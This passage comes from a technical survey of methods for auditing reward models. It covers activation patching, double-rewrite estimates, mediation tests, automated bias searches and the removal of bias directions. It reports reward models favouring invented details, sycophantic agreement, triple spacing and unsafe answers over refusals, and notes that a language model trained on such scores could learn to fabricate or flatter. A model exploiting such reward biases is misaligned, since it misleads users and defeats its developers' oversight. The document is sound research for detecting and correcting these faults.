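On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLP sublayers had the largest shares (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points), but patching them had almost no effect. The largest patching effects came from the first two MLP sublayers (30.31 and 11.53 points) and the first attention sublayer (6.09). Nadaf concludes that shares do not predict causal importance and suggests that parallel pathways compensate when a late sublayer changes.

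Compensation can't explain the result for the last MLP sublayer, because only a normalisation step and the reward head come after it. A more likely explanation is how the software handles answers of different lengths. It copies activations token by token from the beginning and stops where the shorter text ends. If the preferred answer is longer, its final token keeps its original activations, and the reward head uses only that token. Patching the last MLP sublayer at earlier tokens then can't affect the score.

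The large early effects are also suspicious. Helpfulness pairs differed by 6.4 points on average, so a 30-point change is nearly five times the typical difference between a good answer and a worse one. The patch combined the words of one answer with first-layer outputs computed from another, which may have put the network in a state that no real text produces. For ArmoRM, the shares were based on the average of its 19 objectives rather than the weights its gate computes for each prompt, so they were not exact shares of its reward. The experiment is good evidence that the two measures can disagree sharply, but with only three pairs per model, it gives little indication of how often they do.

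### Bias probes with one to three pairs

Nadaf also ran small whole-model tests for five biases. The effect size is the average difference in score between the biased and neutral answers, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. A positive value means the model rewards the bias.

| Bias | Skywork | ArmoRM | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −1.13 | −0.02 | 3 |
| Confident tone | −2.08 | +2.40 | 2 |
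| Formatting | −0.95 | +0.91 | 2 |
| Sycophancy | −5.82 | −11.92 | 2 |

The fifth test, for repetition, had only one pair, so it had no usable standard deviation. Two pairs are far too few to establish that the models differ on confidence and formatting, even though their results have opposite signs. A t-test on either confidence result gives a p-value of about 0.2. The effect sizes are also misleading with so few pairs. Differences of 0.10 and 0.11 points would give an effect size of 14.8, while differences of 1 and 3 points would give 1.4, although their average is 19 times as large. Nadaf calls the probes diagnostic rather than statistical and recommends at least 30 pairs per bias.

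A further experiment added concept directions, such as agreement or verbosity, to Skywork's activations. The reward rose linearly with the amount added, by about 1.0 point per unit for agreement. These slopes may add no causal evidence beyond the directions' alignment with the reward head. For all six concepts, the slope was between 2.8 and 3.0 times that alignment, as simple multiplication would give if the directions entered just before the head. Confidence and hedging also both raised the reward by similar amounts, which suggests that the directions captured something other than the concepts they were named after.

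### Rewriting an answer twice

Editing the text avoids these problems, because the model then runs normally on a real input. But it is hard to change only one attribute. A language model asked to lengthen an answer may also fix its spelling, and the score will reflect both changes. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) cancel such side effects by rewriting the answer twice. The first rewrite changes the attribute and the second changes it back. They then compare the two rewrites' scores and ignore the original's.

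Let w be 1 if the original answer y has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of y with the attribute set to w. The estimated effect for one answer is

- R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if w = 1
- R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if w = 0

where R is the reward. In both cases, the version without the attribute is subtracted from the version with it. The overall estimate is the average over all answers.

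To test the method, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that did, then had GPT-4o rewrite every review. Two of their examples show how the errors arise:

| | Starts with a vowel, has typos | Starts with a consonant, no typos |
|---|---|---|
| Score of original | −7.6 | −5.2 |
| Score of first rewrite | −5.6 | −5.2 |
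| Score of second rewrite | −5.6 | −5.1 |
| Effect of a vowel, original against first rewrite | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Effect of a vowel, first against second rewrite | 0.0 | −0.1 |

Comparing the two original reviews gives a naive estimate that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2.4 points. A single rewrite gives an average effect of −1.0, because GPT-4o also corrected the typos when it changed the first word. Two rewrites give an average of −0.05, because both versions of each review have correct spelling. In the full experiment, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

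The same thing happened in a test of how length affects a sentiment classifier, which should not favour long reviews. As the data was selected to strengthen the correlation between length and positive sentiment, the naive estimate rose steeply, while the double-rewrite estimate barely changed.

On actual reward models, naive estimates were much larger than double-rewrite estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for positive sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may be an artefact of naive evaluation. Their appendix lists ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly chosen answers rewritten for length. The longer version scores 0.019 higher on average when originals are compared with first rewrites, but only 0.002 higher when the two rewrites are compared, though eight answers are too few for a firm estimate.

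The matched maths test in *One Bias After Another* also gave different results from correlations across different answers. The double-rewrite result depends on the instruction given to the rewriter. "Make this longer" allows the rewriter to add useful facts, so the estimate combines the reward for those facts with the reward for padding. An auditor looking for padding should tell the rewriter to add no information.

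### When the side effects do not cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that their estimate is right on average under two assumptions: the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward simply adds to the attribute's effect. The first assumption would fail if lengthening an answer improved its style by 0.3 points and shortening it improved its style by 0.1. The estimate would then be 0.2 points too high, and using more answers would not correct it.

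In *RewardExplainer* (2026), direct rewrites scored lower when the task was to remove an attribute than when it was to add one. A language-model judge rated them 7.97 out of 10 for removal and 9.38 for addition, and a second judge gave 8.43 and 9.44. Rewriting is therefore not equally reliable in both directions, though lower quality doesn't necessarily mean more side effects on the reward. The paper's own method, which guides the rewriter with evidence, narrowed the gap to about 0.3 points with either judge.

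Some attributes also have no clear opposite. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite a neutral question about folding clothes to be positive and then negative, the final version was about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size".

### Changing the text while holding a component fixed

Rewriting an answer to change one attribute shows whether that attribute affects the reward, but not which part of the model is responsible. Patching between two unrelated answers changes many attributes at once. An auditor can combine the two methods by changing the attribute in the text while holding the suspected part at its original value.

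This is a form of causal mediation analysis, which separates an effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the rest. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used it to study gender bias in language models. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" 0.14 times the probability it gave "she". Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. Holding individual neurons or attention heads fixed during such changes showed that relatively few of them carried much of the effect.

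For a reward model, let y₁ be the version of an answer with the attribute and y₀ the version without it, both taken from a double rewrite. Let C be the component's value. The auditor calculates

- the total change, T = r(y₁) − r(y₀)
- the remaining change, D = r(y₁ with C set to its value in y₀) − r(y₀)

The fraction of the change that passes through the component is (T − D)/T. Suppose the long version scores 4.2 and the short one 3.0, so T = 4.2 − 3.0 = 1.2. Holding a group of length features at their short-version values lowers the long version's score to 3.3. Then D = 3.3 − 3.0 = 0.3, so holding those features fixed has removed 75% of the length effect. The auditor should average T and D over many answers before dividing, because a single T close to zero would make the fraction meaningless.

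If the component is made of features that the linear head reads directly, T − D is the difference between its contributions to the two scores, so the auditor doesn't need to rerun the model. The share and the direct effect are then the same. The text edit is still essential because it shows whether the component responds to length or to something that usually comes with it. For components in earlier layers, the auditor has to rerun the layers above and should expect those layers to compensate for the change.

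The combined test can produce several patterns:

| Reward change after the text edit | Component | Reward change with the component held fixed | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Moves | Mostly disappears | The component carries the effect |
| Clear | Moves | Stays the same | The reward doesn't depend on the component here, or other parts compensate |
| Clear | Moves | Grows | The component opposes the effect |
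| Clear | Doesn't move | Stays the same | Another part is responsible |
| None | Moves | Appears | The component cancels another effect |
| None | Moves | Still none | The component tracks the attribute without affecting the reward |

If the rewrite changed the attribute but left both the reward and the component unchanged, the original association probably came from a confound. The fifth row describes the hidden fault from the length-penalty example.

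Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) ran part of this test in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. They found neurons whose activity correlated with length, paragraph breaks, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text, and held them all at their median values. In GRM, a 2-billion-parameter reward model, the longer answer then scored higher 51.7% of the time, down from 54.9%. In FsfairX, a larger model, the figure rose from 63.2% to 63.4%.

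The neurons held fixed in GRM apparently carried some of its preference for length. The FsfairX result fits the second row of the table, but it could also be because the researchers held only 0.085% of its neurons fixed, compared with 1.7% of GRM's, and may have missed the ones that mattered. They also compared different answers rather than rewrites of the same answer, so some of the preference for longer answers may have been justified.

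The experiment needs a control. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends also patching unrelated states and repeating the test on new kinds of prompt. If holding a random group of equally active features fixed also removes 75% of the length effect, the experiment has not shown that the suspected features in particular cause it.

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found three attention heads in a language model that could substitute for one another in producing sycophancy. The ten most important heads together accounted for only 1.6–4.4% of the effect of whole layers. An auditor who finds no effect from single components should therefore hold related components fixed together before ruling them out.

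### Activations the model never produces

Holding a component fixed can create an unnatural combination of values. Long answers usually have high values for both length and detail, so setting only the length feature to its short-answer value may produce activations that no real answer would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. If natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle.

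This may do no harm. At the last layer, any change at right angles to the reward head's weights doesn't change the score. But in other cases the edit activates a normally inactive pathway and produces the expected result for the wrong reason.

Grant and colleagues built a small network to show that an intervention can raise a score through a unit that natural inputs never activate. The network has three units whose outputs add up to a score, and a positive score means that an input belongs to class A. Inputs from class A activate the first or second unit, and inputs from class B activate none. No natural input activates the third unit. They then added the average difference between the classes to an input from class B. Its score rose from 0 to 0.5, as expected if the added direction represents class A, but the whole increase came from the third unit. Someone who saw only the score would wrongly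 conclude that they had found the network's normal mechanism.

An edit can also seem safe on one kind of prompt but change the output on another, so the auditor should repeat it in different contexts. Nadaf's software can flag edited activations that are unusually far from natural ones, given how the activations normally vary together. Using values from a real rewrite is generally safer than setting a component to zero or multiplying it by five, as Shi and colleagues did with a safety feature. Smaller edits also help, because an effect that appears only beyond the component's normal range is unlikely to matter for ordinary answers. But Grant and colleagues warn that keeping edited activations close to natural ones reduces the risk of hidden pathways without eliminating it.

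## Searching for proxies that nobody listed

The component test compares parts of the reward with a chosen attribute, and a rewrite needs an instruction about what to change. An auditor using these methods can therefore miss a proxy that nobody thought of. Automated searches start without a list of attributes and produce short descriptions of what seems to earn reward. One search found that a leading reward model raises the scores of some answers when three spaces separate the words instead of one, which few people would have guessed. Each description is a hypothesis that the auditor still has to test.

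### Patterns in the preference labels

A reward model learns its proxies from preference pairs, so an auditor can begin there. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for the qualities that predict which answer people chose. Their method needs only the answers and the labels:

1. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content. The researchers subtract one answer's list from the other's and train an SAE on the differences.
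2. A language model reads five pairs on which a feature is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the answers. Another model uses the description to label 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the description only if these labels correlate significantly with the feature's values.
3. For each remaining feature, they fit a logistic regression to the preference labels:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α + βz + γℓ)

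Here z is the feature's value for the pair, which is positive when answer A has more of the quality and negative when B does. ℓ is the difference in word count, so β measures how well the feature predicts the choice between answers of similar length. The SAE has only 32 features, and about four are active on each pair. Longer feature lists mostly added near-duplicates.

The first two steps don't use the labels. They identify what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the ways the paired answers differ. If both answers to every prompt agree with the user, for example, the data can't be used to measure a preference for agreement. The regression then identifies expressed preferences, the differences that predict which answer people chose.

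How developers generate a dataset's answers strongly affects what the dataset can measure. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM took its answers from 21 language models, and its pairs differ mostly in tone and in whether the answer engages with the question. Community Alignment prompted one model for four answers with diverse values, so its pairs differ more in content, such as whether they mention social justice. A reward model gets no direct information about qualities that never vary within its training pairs, but it may still give them weight. An auditor should therefore not assume that the reward model ignores a feature because it is missing from the list.

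Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets: LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), Community Alignment, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, PRISM, Reddit comments ranked by upvotes, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture. They removed most questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding. The table gives some of their results. The last column shows by how many percentage points an answer's predicted chance of winning changes when the answer has the quality and its rival does not.

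| Dataset | Quality | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Complies with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |

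Directness and structured formatting consistently made an answer more likely to win, but most preferences were specific to one dataset and some conflicted between datasets. Flippant jokes, for example, helped on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets, so a reward model may learn from contradictory labels.

The sustainability result shows why the description alone can mislead. Annotators probably rejected answers that mentioned sustainability because it was irrelevant to the request. In the examples, someone asks for stylish formal outfits or help building a website, and the losing answer talks about renting clothes or choosing a host that uses renewable energy. Hostility to environmentalism seems less likely, since 75% of Community Alignment's annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalise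 sustainability itself, even where it is relevant.

Annotators can also disagree about whether a quality is desirable. In Community Alignment, the regression weight for prose over bulleted lists averaged −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42 between annotators. If the weights are normally distributed, about 19% of annotators have a positive weight, close to the researchers' own estimate of 18%. Rewarding lists therefore suits most of these annotators, but not the nearly one-fifth who prefer prose.

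### Relabelling the votes against refusals

In most of the pairs behind LMArena's strongest preference, the user had asked for toxic material, and one model correctly refused while the other often produced something unsafe. Voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. To test the effect on a reward model, Movva and colleagues trained one with 3 billion parameters on the LMArena votes. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 was 8.9%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

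They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained the model again. Safety accuracy rose by 37 percentage points to 46.2%, and accuracy in the other categories did not change significantly. This is much stronger evidence than the regression, because they changed the suspected cause and the reward model's behaviour changed with it. But the new model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, so the refusal votes may be only part of the problem.

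The 32 features don't cover everything a reward model can learn. They predicted preferences with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data, so they achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. They achieved 93% of that improvement on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so the descriptions must miss much of what a reward model learns from HH-RLHF.

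The regression is fit to people's labels, but an auditor could fit it to a reward model's choices instead. If a feature predicted those choices more strongly than it predicted the labels, training might have exaggerated the preference, as it did with the attributes Bharadwaj and colleagues studied.

### Proposing biases and testing them

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, searched a reward model directly. They chose Skywork-V2-8B, which led RewardBench 2 at the time, and needed only its scores. An attribute counts as a bias under their definition if adding it raises the average reward while a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually prefers the answer without it. The search has four steps:

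1. Six open language models answer prompts on a topic, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model looks at several answers to the same prompt and proposes attributes that go with high scores. The researchers don't mention that they are looking for biases, so that the model won't simply repeat known ones.
2. A rewriting model adds each attribute to existing answers and changes as little else as possible. The reward model and the judge each compare the rewrites with the originals.
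3. The program keeps the attributes that best combine a high reward with a low opinion from the judge. A language model proposes four variations on each, and the new attributes go back to step 2.
4. After several rounds, the researchers test the survivors on new prompts with three different rewriting models.

Each search tested 320 attributes. The researchers took 17 candidates from 20 topics to a final test, and 10 passed. To pass, an attribute had to produce a significant effect on both the reward model and the judge with at least two of the three rewriters. The table shows five of the ten, with the range across rewriters. The judge's figures count a tie as half a win.

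| Attribute | Topic | Change in reward | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | +1.0 to +1.3 | 2% |
| Unsourced quotation from a named official | Made-up events | +1.1 to +1.3 | 8–18% |
| Claims to learn continuously | The model's own consciousness | +0.6 to +1.0 | 11–12% |
| Suggests a mental health professional | Conspiracy theories | +2.5 to +3.2 | 17–26% |
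| Describes mistakes that lead to getting caught | Unethical behaviour | +0.1 to +1.9 | 21–57% |

The search that found the triple-space bias began with a typo in one of the sampled answers. The first proposal was "contains minor spelling or typographical errors", which lowered the reward by 0.40 points. A variation, repeated words, lowered it by 0.76. The next one, extra spacing, raised it by 0.91, and triple spacing followed. Neither of the first two attributes was a bias, so a search that stopped at its initial proposals would have missed the effect. Wang and colleagues also compared five rounds of refinement with three rounds and a single large batch. Five rounds did best and the single batch did worst, though they ran each version only once.

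The spacing effect also depended on the topic. It ranged from +2.37 points on conspiracy theories to −3.68 on workplace emails, but averaged only 0.07 across all 20 topics, so a test on a broad mixture of prompts would probably have missed it. Lists similarly added only 0.02 points on a broad mixture but 2.30 on requests for how-to guides.

### A reward for invented details

The unsourced quotations were a special case of a broader fault. Wang and colleagues had asked about plausible events that never happened, such as a newspaper correction or a secret update to a video game. Most of the original answers in their examples admitted that the model couldn't verify the claim. After finding that a fabricated quotation raised the score, the researchers wrote by hand a more general attribute that covered any specific but false details about the event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.5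 points on average, but the judge preferred the invented version only 16% of the time. A language model trained on these scores could learn to make up convincing details.

The search found a real effect, but its description was too narrow. An auditor who removed only the reward for quotations would have left most of the problem in place. It is therefore worth testing broader and narrower versions of any description before acting on it.

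Some of the other findings are less clearly faults. Many of the original answers were bare refusals such as "I can't help with that", and the rewriters added a sentence about seeking support or reporting the behaviour. The extra sentence may raise the score because it lengthens a very short answer. The rewriters had instructions to keep the length about the same, but that is hard with a five-word answer. The researchers also compared each original with a single rewrite, so side effects of rewriting do not cancel out as they would in the double-rewrite method of Reber and colleagues. Triple spacing is less prone to such side effects, because a simple program can add the spaces without changing the words.

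Because the search relies on Claude as a judge, it will also discard any undesirable attribute that both Claude and the reward model favour, such as a mild form of flattery.

To estimate how much the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted biases towards affirmative openings such as "Certainly", section headers and bulleted lists. They added a bonus to the score of any answer with the attribute, plus random noise. The test covered only the first step, where the language model proposes attributes. The model could still propose the right attribute when the noise was much larger than the bonus. It did best when a moderate share of the sampled answers had the attribute, and often failed when nearly all or nearly none did. Each estimate comes from only ten trials, so the exact rates are uncertain, and results on biases planted in this way are weak evidence of how well a decomposition would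 do.

### Rubrics that imitate a reward model

A separate description for each bias doesn't show how a reward model weighs one quality against another. Sodhi and colleagues instead search for a complete rubric that reproduces the model's choices. Their method, called ARGO, needs a set of answer pairs and the reward model's preference probabilities. It looks for the rubric that minimises

average KL(p, q), where KL(p, q) = p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

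Here p is the probability that the reward model prefers the first answer, and q is the same probability for a language-model judge that follows the rubric. If p = 0.8, a rubric that gives q = 0.6 has a divergence of 0.09 on that pair, and one that gives q = 0.2 has a divergence of 0.83. The objective therefore penalises a rubric more for strongly reversing the reward model's preference than for slightly weakening it.

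A language model writes candidate rubrics, and the judge applies each one to the training pairs. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to write rubrics with a low divergence, and its next prompt also includes the results of earlier attempts. For one reward model, the early rubrics had elaborate rules for capping the score, while later ones dropped most of these rules and matched the reward model better.

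Rubrics trained to match a reward model of general users' preferences agreed with that model on about 76% of new pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained on the users' original labels. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in the labels, which gives the rubrics a cleaner target. The rubrics trained on the reward model's choices may also have had an advantage because they were tested against the same model. Even these rubrics disagreed with the reward model on about a quarter of the pairs, so the model may rely on proxies that they don't mention.

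### General users and experts

The researchers also ran ARGO on a reward model trained on the preferences of experts who knew more about OpenAI's policies. The two models' rubrics differed most on whether to challenge the user and how confident to sound:

| | General users' reward model | Experts' reward model |
|---|---|---|
| User's premise | Favours accepting it over questioning it | Favours a targeted clarification when key information is missing |
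| Confidence | Favours an affirmative, confident tone and may penalise caution | Penalises overclaiming and invented details |
| Accuracy | Values concrete output even with minor inaccuracies | Ranks accuracy near the top |
| Extras | Favours unrequested suggestions | Penalises menus of options and unneeded tips |

Sodhi and colleagues describe the general users' pattern as mild sycophancy and warn that training on it could produce overly agreeable models. The pattern fits the whole-model results on agreement and confidence, and the search found it without having either attribute on a list. But the two groups saw different prompts and answers, which may explain part of the difference between them. Running both reward models on the same pairs would help separate the effect of the people from the effect of the data.

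A rubric that matches well can still contain lines that have no effect. The judge already favors some answers without a rubric, and reinforcement learning does little to remove harmless sentences. An auditor could remove one line at a time and measure how much the agreement falls, and could also run the judge with no rubric for a baseline. Finally, the auditor should check whether the reward model itself gives higher scores to answers that accept a false premise.

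### Explaining one pair at a time

A single rubric for all prompts can miss preferences that matter only for some of them. *RewardExplainer* instead trains a language model to explain the reward model's individual choices. Given a prompt and two scored answers, the language model lists behaviours that might have led to the higher score, such as "restates the original equation before solving it".

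The explainer first trains on 4,825 examples of explanations written by GPT-4o. It then proposes several behaviours for each of 4,000 new pairs of answers. A rewriting model tests each behaviour by adding it to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise the reward model's score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower the score. A round of direct preference optimisation then trains the explainer to prefer behaviours that passed both tests over an equal number of failures.

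One example involves the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is v = −1. A reward model gave 4.8 points to a wrong answer that worked step by step to v = 24, and 2.4 to another wrong answer that only stated v = 4. Adding a step-by-step explanation to the short answer raised its score by 1.3 points, and removing the steps from the long one lowered its score by 3.6. Showing the working is usually a good sign, but here the model rewarded it even though the working was faulty.

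To look for biases, the researchers took 50 pairs scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B. They kept only behaviours that passed both tests on pairs where the reward model disagreed with people, and a language model grouped these into six patterns:

- padding the answer
- using polished, prestigious language
- repeating details from the user's question
- adding loosely related topics
- sounding more decisive
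- adding precise-looking estimates of uncertainty

The last two pull in different directions, since a reward model could favour both false confidence and false precision about doubt.

A separate analysis of 100 pairs produced 15 general preferences, including one for answering "plainly and upfront" and another for expanding into broader context. Both may be real, but an auditor can't use them together to predict which of two answers will win without knowing when each applies.

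Fine-tuning RM-Mistral-7B on pairs built around its biases raised its score on a reward-hacking benchmark from 70.2 to 78.7. Fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the gain did not require finding the biases.

### Good predictions with the wrong cause

*RewardExplainer* also shows that a description can predict which answer a reward model prefers without identifying what causes the preference. In one test, a judge sees a description and two answers, and picks the answer that fits the description better. Across three reward models, the judge picked the higher-scoring answer 82–92% of the time, but only 38–48% of the descriptions passed the rewriting test in both directions.

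The gap arises because any two answers differ in many ways. If the winner is longer, friendlier and correct, all three descriptions will match it, even if the reward model responded only to correctness. Some failures may come from the rewriter, since removing a behaviour cleanly is difficult. But the test counts any change in the right direction, however small, so a quarter of the descriptions would pass both halves if every rewrite moved the score up or down at random.

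Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, found an even larger gap in text classifiers. They prompt a language model to propose surface patterns as short code rules, such as one that checks whether a text contains the word "never". A program runs each rule on the data and keeps those associated with a label in two separate samples. For each surviving rule, they have a language model edit texts to remove the pattern while keeping their meaning, and check whether the classifier's prediction changes.

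For film reviews, the rules used words such as "excellent" to predict the correct label with more than 80% precision, but none of the 13 rules that Ravuru and Srivastava could test significantly affected the classifier. It still labeled a review positive without the word "excellent" if the rest of the review was positive. In another task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the classifier BERT relied on nine of ten patterns, while a related model, RoBERTa, relied on six. The pattern with the strongest association in the data affected neither model. An auditor therefore can't infer a reward model's proxies from its training data alone, because two models trained on the same data may use different ones.

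Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first part of their method on RewardBench 2, without testing any reward model. Apologetic refusals were the strongest sign of a preferred answer in the safety questions, where the odds of being preferred were 161 times as high with the pattern as without it. Much of this is presumably exempt, since refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request. Markdown headers were a signal in the factual questions, and length was one even in the category that tests how models handle ties. A reward model that relied on such patterns could score well for the wrong reasons. None of the 95 rules proposed for the questions about following precise instructions survived, which could mean that the answers contain no shortcut or only that no simple rule can express it.

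### Choosing a search

The searches need different kinds of access and have different blind spots:

| Search | What the auditor needs | Main cost | Proxies it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movva and colleagues | Answers and preference labels | Embeddings and automatic descriptions | Qualities that don't vary within pairs or that the embedding ignores |
| Wang and colleagues | Reward scores for new answers | Calls to the judge | Attributes absent from the samples or shared with the judge |
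| Sodhi and colleagues | Reward model's preference probabilities | Reinforcement learning with many judge calls | Preferences specific to one kind of prompt |
| *RewardExplainer* | Reward scores for pairs and rewrites | Rewriting, plus about 3.5 hours on one GPU for the smaller explainers | Behaviours that a small edit can't add or remove |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | Text and labels, plus a model for the causal test | Generating rules and edits | Anything that a simple rule can't express, such as tone |

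A developer who owns the preference data should probably start with the method of Movva and colleagues, because it costs little and can reveal a fault before anyone trains a reward model. But it would be unlikely to find triple spacing, since an embedding that represents meaning may barely register the extra spaces. An outsider with access only to scores can use the search by Wang and colleagues, which covers new prompts but costs more for each attribute it tests. In their experiments, the judge was the main expense, and its cost limited the study to one family of reward models.

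All of these searches test many descriptions, so they need the same precautions against chance findings as large component searches. The auditor should finalize the wording of a description before measuring its effect on new prompts, preferably with a double rewrite.

Confirming a description doesn't show which part of the reward model is responsible, but it provides the named attribute that the component test requires. Spacing is especially convenient because a program can measure and change it exactly. Wang and colleagues suggest studying such low-level quirks to learn how reward models work internally. They also searched inside the model for undesirable SAE features that raise the reward. Their first attempts were less fruitful than the search by rewriting, but they think the approach is worth pursuing.

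## Removing a proxy and checking what takes its place

Removing a suspected proxy tests the diagnosis as well as repairing the model. If the auditor has found the right part of the model, removing it should end the faulty preference without harming the model's other judgements. If the preference remains, the auditor may have missed some of the proxy. If accuracy drops, the removed part may also have contributed to sound judgements. Even if the removal passes both tests, a language model later trained on the edited reward may develop a different bias.

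### Subtracting a direction

*One Bias After Another* removes a bias from the activations that the reward head reads. For length, the researchers averaged the activations for verbose correct solutions, subtracted the average for concise correct solutions, and scaled the difference to have length 1. This gives a direction p. They then subtracted the part of each answer's activations that lies along p:

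h′ = h − α(p·h)p

Setting α = 1 removes the entire component along p. Before removing several directions, the researchers made them perpendicular to one another to avoid subtracting anything twice. Because the reward head is linear, the edit is equivalent to changing the head's weights from w to w − α(w·p)p.

The small model used earlier to explain sparse features shows how such an edit can do harm. Its reward head is (2, 1, −1) and its length direction is (0, 0.6, −0.8). Removing that direction changes the head to (2, 0.16, 0.12). Before the edit, answer A, which has better working, scored only 2.9 against 2.8 for the longer answer B. After the edit, A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. But the reward weight of the working feature also falls, from 2.0 to 1.3, because its direction overlaps with the length direction.

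### Length, hedging and position

The table shows how often a correct solution beat an incorrect one in the matched maths test, before and after the researchers removed the length direction.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
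| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |

For three of the four newer models, removing the proxy closed most of the accuracy gap between concise and verbose solutions and barely changed accuracy on concise ones, as expected if the diagnosis was right. Skywork-Llama-8B improved by only 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant, so most of its penalty for verbose solutions must come from something other than the proxy. DeBERTa no longer preferred longer solutions, and it did no better than chance on either concise or verbose ones.

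For hedging, the researchers built the direction from the hedged and direct answers described earlier. Removing it cut the average penalty for hedging a correct answer from 22.6 percentage points to about zero. It also made the preference for direct answers depend on whether the model got the question right, a useful signal that the bias had apparently hidden. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B had almost always preferred the direct version of the correct answer. After the removal, it did so on 65.4% of the questions it got right and 33.7% of those it got wrong.

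These tests used the same hedging phrase that defined the direction. On RewardBench 2, which has ordinary answers, removing the direction changed the preferred answer in 257 cases. GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred answers as somewhat more uncertain (3.3 versus 2.4 out of 10), so the effect extends to other wording.

Results for position were less consistent. The researchers listed four options and moved the correct one between positions A and D. On maths questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3, but Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's fell only from 17.2 to 16.0 and Skywork-Llama-8B's didn't improve.

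The best removal strength α also varied between models. In the test of low, medium and high confidence labels, full removal raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing half left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation unchanged. An auditor should therefore choose the strength for each model, using data that isn't in the final test.

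### What the removals cost

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% when length, position and hedging were removed together. The researchers had counted any loss reliably smaller than 5 points as acceptable. That margin is generous, since only about 5 points separated the top five models on the leaderboard. Some individual losses were larger than the average, such as AllenAI-Llama-8B's drop from 79.8% to 77.9% after length was removed.

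Scores can shrink without changing accuracy. In one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction reduced the average gap between chosen and rejected answers from 20.2 points to 5.2 but changed accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Under a KL penalty, dividing every score by four has the same effect as making the penalty four times as strong. A language model trained on the edited reward might therefore show less bias only because it changed less during training.

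The researchers also tested best-of-64 selection on general instructions, using a new length direction built from answers to similar prompts. The average absolute correlation between length and score among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. In a length-adjusted comparison, the answers chosen by the edited versions of four reward models beat those chosen by the originals 51.5–54.4% of the time. The edited AllenAI-Llama-8B won only 46.2% of the time, even though its length correlation had moved almost to zero. In that model, the direction probably carried something useful as well as the length bias.

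### Why agreement resisted removal

The same method failed for agreement with the user. On BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, removing the agreement direction reduced the rate at which Skywork-Qwen-8B followed a wrong suggestion from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions it could not answer alone, correct suggestions led it to the right answer only 16.8% of the time, down from 57.0%. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because a model that can't answer a question alone can benefit from a suggestion only by giving it weight. In maths, removing the direction made AllenAI-Llama-8B follow wrong suggestions more often (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and benefit from correct ones much less (27.6%, down from 96.3%).

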